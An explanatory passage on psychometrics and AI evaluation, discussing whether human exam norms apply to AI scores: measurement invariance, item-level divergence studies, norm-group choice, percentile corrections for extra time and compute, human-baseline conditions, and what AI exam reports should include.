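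Human norms can fail to apply to an AI score in two ways. In a population mismatch, the questions relate to the ability differently in models than in people. For example, a long word problem might be hard for people because they lose track of the numbers, but easy for a model that has the whole text available at every step. In a construct mismatch, the trait or ability being measured may not exist in the same form in models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, so it is unclear what a personality score would mean for a language model.

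Psychometricians call the condition for comparing two groups measurement invariance. In symbols, it is:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the result on the test, ξ (xi) is the ability, g is the group (people or models) and F is the probability distribution of results. The equation means that people and models of the same ability have the same probability of each result. If people of a certain ability get a question right 60 percent of the time, models of the same ability must also get it right 60 percent of the time.

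Similar overall scores are not enough to establish that human norms apply to a model. Suppose a personality questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5 and reverses the scoring of half its statements. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on half the statements and 2 on the rest, for an average of 3. That is well within the normal human range, although the answers contain no information about personality. It is much harder to get a good score on a difficult exam by answering this way, so the problem is more serious for personality tests of AI than for exams.

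Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested the premise on real exams. They compared people with six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each chatbot 20 times. One exam was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students. The other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people.

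On the chemistry test, the chatbots averaged about 76 percent and the students about 71 percent, but they found different questions hard. On a question that followed a solution through several changes of volume and concentration, 92 percent of the chatbots' answers were correct, compared with 43 percent of the students'. On a question about a diagram of dissolved particles, the students scored 92 percent and the chatbots 48 percent.

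The researchers then looked for questions that people and chatbots with similar scores on the rest of the test had different chances of answering correctly. The more reliable of their two methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method then flagged no entrance-exam questions but repeatedly flagged a few chemistry questions, including one of the original 10.

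This is good evidence against full measurement invariance on these two tests. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because the study pooled older and newer chatbots of very different ability, and 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent test takers. The newest models may also no longer have some of the weaknesses, particularly with diagrams.

Invariance can fail even when all the test-takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how difficult the same questions were for models in English and in other languages. On average, 48 percent of the questions in a mathematics benchmark and 32 percent of those in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, became easier or harder relative to the rest when the language changed. So comparisons between AI scores may also need some of the caution that critics recommend for comparing AI scores with human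 ones.

Another way to test the premise is to check whether the same things are hard for people and models, and in Vietnam they mostly weren't. Nguyen and colleagues ranked 18 exams by the average student mark and by each model's mark, and none of the eight models' rankings had a statistically significant correlation with the students'. For Qwen3.5-27B, the correlation was 0.04. The 2025 mathematics paper had the lowest student average, 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it.

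With only 18 exams, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The averages also come from different groups of students, since nearly everyone took mathematics but fewer than half took history. Still, the scores of Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.86, so the order of difficulty was similar for both models.

Studies of individual questions give mixed evidence on how well difficulty for models matches difficulty for people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no correlation between the two on most datasets. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes evidence that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty but get the absolute levels wrong. On a Brazilian national test with 1,031 questions, for instance, ten models systematically underestimated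 how hard the questions were for people.

Exams written for people may also leave out skills that test-takers can be assumed to have. The AIME, a US mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that success on such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. A good AIME score makes it very likely that a student is competent at arithmetic, but this kind of inference may not hold for a model.

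A defender of exam scores can drop the claim about broad ability and claim only that the system does about as well on questions like these as people at that percentile. This narrower claim doesn't require models to work the way people do, but the score does have to hold on similar questions that weren't on the exam, which researchers can test by writing new ones.

To test the broad claim, researchers would need outcomes from outside the exam, like those used to study whether MCAT and LSAT scores earned with extra time predict later results. They could match people and AI systems on exam scores, give both the same legal or medical work, and compare its quality. Comparing the two groups' patterns of exam answers can't replace this, because it would miss an advantage that was the same on every question.

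### Which people belong in the norm group?

The choice of norm group has little to do with time, but it can matter more than any time limit. In the bar exam dispute, GPT-4's rank fell from about the 90th percentile to about the 48th when Martínez compared it only with people who had passed.

The percentile for a given mark can change even more from one year of the same exam to the next. In Vietnam's economics and law exam, a mark of 6.00 out of 10 was higher than the marks of 8 percent of candidates in 2025 and 74 percent in 2026, when the paper was apparently much harder. The number of perfect scores fell from 1,451 to 2. A mark is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the results of people who sat the same paper.

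A more basic objection is that an AI system has no natural norm group. The obvious comparison for a 17-year-old who takes the SAT is other 17-year-olds, because they are competing for college places. An AI system has no such competitors, so the best comparison depends on its intended use. A law firm considering it for drafting contracts, for example, should care how it compares with practicing lawyers. Exam norms rarely include practicing lawyers, some of whom may have forgotten much of what they knew for the bar exam.

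Time affects this premise because a norm may combine scores earned under different time limits, as the LSAT's does now that many test takers have extra time.

### Correcting a percentile for extra time

If the other premises hold, a simple calculation shows how much extra time could distort a rank. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and an AI system that exceeded the limit scored 600. If everyone in the norm group would gain g points from a comparable extension, the system's corrected percentile is:

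100 × Φ((600 − 500 − g)/100)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. With no gain, the system is one standard deviation above the mean, at the 84th percentile. A gain of 7 points, as in the GRE experiment, puts it 0.93 standard deviations above the new mean, at the 82nd percentile. A gain of 30 points, as for the stronger students in SAT math, puts it at the 76th percentile.

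The same gain has different effects at other scores:

| Gain of the norm group | Percentile of a 500 | Percentile of a 600 | Percentile of a 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 | 84 | 97.7 |
| 7 points | 47 | 82 | 97.3 |
| 30 points | 38 | 76 | 95.5 |

The correction looks smallest for the highest score partly because of how percentiles work. If people gain 30 points, the share who beat a system scoring 700 still nearly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.5 percent.

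The experiments show that extra time helps some people more than others, whereas the calculation assumes that everyone gains equally. If extra time leaves people in the same order, the system's percentile depends only on the gain of the people whom extra time would raise to the system's score. In SAT math, moderately strong students gained about 30 points, which would put a 600 at the 76th percentile. That is a better estimate than the 79th, which is based on the average student's gain of about 20 points.

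The average gain from extra time could also be too large a correction for an AI system with a high score. In the foreword to Margolis and Feinberg, Raymond reports that low scorers benefited most from more time on the US medical licensing exam.

People with the same score may also gain different amounts, which spreads the scores out. If gains average 30 points with a standard deviation of 40 and are unrelated to the original scores, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 100 to √(100² + 40²), or about 108. The system is then at the 74th percentile instead of the 76th.

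It is much harder to satisfy the assumption that the extensions are comparable, because the gains of 7 and 30 points came from only about 50 percent more time. Tokens also don't convert to human hours at a fixed rate, so even a perfect experiment on people wouldn't show which human time limit matches a given AI run.

Working backward avoids part of this problem. A 600 would fall to the 50th percentile only if the norm group gained 100 points, more than three times the largest gain in the table. Someone who thinks a gain that large is impossible on a particular exam can conclude that the system would still be above average, without knowing its exact percentile.

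### How the type of exam changes the verdict

Whether such a correction makes sense depends on the two premises about time. The table gives a real exam or contest for each combination, and a verdict on an AI system that took longer than the limit:

| | Speed is not part of the ability | Speed is part of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The limit hardly affects people's scores | Stanford 10 school achievement test. Time gives no reason to doubt the percentile. | Simulated patients on the US medical licensing exam. The rank may stand, but the system hasn't shown that it can treat patients in time. |
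| The limit clearly affects people's scores | SAT math in 2000. The percentile is too high and needs a correction. | Codeforces programming contests. The percentile doesn't apply unless the system's time counts too. |

Strict timing barely changed students' scores on the Stanford 10, so giving an AI model more time does little to weaken a comparison between its score and the student norms. The questions might still measure something different in a model than they do in students.

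Few candidates can have been short of time on the simulated patients, since a limit five minutes shorter made little difference in most cases. A system that needed three days could still fairly claim that its decisions were as good as a strong candidate's. But a hospital needs to know whether the system can treat patients, and it is too slow to do that.

Codeforces rewards speed, but if a system exceeds the time limit, its developer can still report how many problems it solved, which supports the claim that it can find correct answers. To give the system a rank, the developer has to count its actual time or use human times instead, as OpenAI did with o3, and the rank depends on that choice.

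Some exams are hard to classify. People disagree about whether the bar exam should measure speed. The International Mathematical Olympiad probably belongs with SAT math, but nobody has measured how much contestants would gain from more time, so there is no known way to correct an AI's score for a run of two or three days.

### Is extra computation an accommodation?

A developer might defend a three-day run by comparing it to extra time for students. Students who get extra time on the SAT receive an ordinary percentile with no flag, and the developer could argue that an AI system's score should be treated the same way.

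The usual case for extra time rests on the distinction between access skills, which a student needs in order to take the test, and target skills, which the test is meant to measure. Extra time on a history exam makes up for a student's slow reading, but she still has to know the history. An AI system often spends its extra computation trying a method, finding a mistake and starting again. On a mathematics exam, this is the target skill, so the extra computation may supply what the exam is meant to measure.

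Even a closer comparison wouldn't settle whether human norms apply to an AI score. MCAT and LSAT scores earned with extra time overpredict people's later results, so reporting a percentile without a note about the extra time doesn't prove that the score has its usual meaning.

The developer's better reply is that a power test isn't meant to limit thinking time. People solve harder problems on such a test by thinking longer, and any time limit is there for practical reasons. Someone who needs six hours to find a proof has still found it by their own reasoning. By this argument, the system doesn't need an accommodation, because it hasn't broken any rule that matters to the ability being tested.

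This reply is convincing for the answer claim and for the claim that the system can solve such problems given enough time. It supports the rank claim only if the norm group's thinking time wasn't limited either, which is roughly true of the Stanford 10 but clearly false of the olympiad.

The comparison to a power test also applies only to one test taker's thinking. Even with no time limit, a power test doesn't let 64 people work on the same paper and hand in the best answers. A developer who makes this comparison should therefore report the score from a single run separately from the result with many attempts.

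The analogy fits some obstacles for AI systems, such as a token cap that cuts off a model after it has found the answer but before it can give it. Converting a diagram into a format the model can read also removes a barrier to access, as long as the test isn't meant to measure diagram reading.

### Measuring people properly

Sometimes the human test-takers need the obstacle removed. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much viewing conditions affect people's scores on benchmarks that ask questions about images. In one condition, people saw each image for only 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. In another, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they wanted. Questions had two answer options in both conditions.

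People got 66.9 percent right after glimpsing the images and 81.0 percent when they saw the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 beat the first score but only 6 beat the second, even though the models' answers were the same in both comparisons. More viewing time alone raised human accuracy by 8.8 points, and seeing the question first added another 5.2 when time was unlimited.

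An 80-millisecond glimpse is far stricter than any exam's time limit, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about exams. But few benchmark reports give enough detail for a reader to notice even a difference this large. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on image benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

Even with unlimited time, people got only 60.6 percent right on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the benchmark's published human score is 98.95 percent. The researchers suggest that some details may have been too small to see on a screen of fixed size. If good eyesight is only an access skill on V\*, people should be allowed to zoom in before anyone concludes that a model sees better than they do.

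Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 32.4 percent included a comparison with a human baseline. About 53 percent gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

### What an AI exam report should include

For several years, researchers have asked for better human baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argued that claims of superhuman performance were not adequately supported, and recommended publishing each person's answers along with the training and instructions they received. *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring system for benchmarks, gives a benchmark full marks on human performance only if it explains how that performance was measured.

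More recent proposals cover test conditions in more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how much time they had, and how their conditions differed from the AI system's. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and letting people see the question first and work at their own pace.

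Other researchers want evaluators to state their assumptions. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators would explain what they mean by capability and justify the statistical model they use to infer it from a score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies, found agreement that reporting is a weak area of AI evaluation.

For a system that took a human exam, the most useful details are the ones that let readers check the premises about time and the norm group:

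| What to report | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Tokens, total computation and elapsed time | Whether the system exceeded the limit, and in what sense |
| Attempts made, answers submitted and the method of choosing | Whether the score describes one run or a selection from many |
| Scores at several budgets | Whether the result depends on an unusually large budget |
| People's scores with the standard limit and with ample time | How far extra time would change the norm |
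| Who was in the norm group, and when they took the exam | Whether the percentile answers the reader's question |

Scores at several token budgets are particularly useful because they don't depend on how many tokens are treated as equal to an hour of human work. If a system scores 600 at every budget from 20,000 tokens to 2 million, it doesn't matter much which budget corresponds to three human hours. But if it scores 450 at the low end and 700 at the high end, a single percentile is close to meaningless. METR's RE-Bench also measured people at several time limits, so readers could see where the human and AI curves crossed.

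A short report could cover most of this. For example (the numbers are invented), it might state that a system scored 600 in one attempt with a budget of 540,000 tokens, and 540 with a tenth of that budget. It might also state that 600 is the 84th percentile among students who had three hours, and would be about the 76th if time and a half raised those students' scores by 30 points. A developer could write such a report for any exam with a published norm and a timing experiment.

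The timing experiments are the most expensive part because they need so many people. If scores have a standard deviation of 100, estimating the average gain with a standard error of 3 points takes about 2,200 people under each time limit, unless the same people take the test under both. A norm also needs a large sample. With only 100 people, an estimated percentile rank of 84 has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, about twice the correction for a 7-point gain.

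Few AI developers could recruit that many people and persuade them to try as hard as they would on a real exam. Exam makers can do this more easily, because they can vary the time per question in an unscored section, as the College Board did with the SAT. The Vietnamese study based its norm on more than a million students, but it had no such experiment to draw on. The students had 50 minutes for most subjects, including English, which had 40 questions, and it is unknown how much better they would have done with more time.
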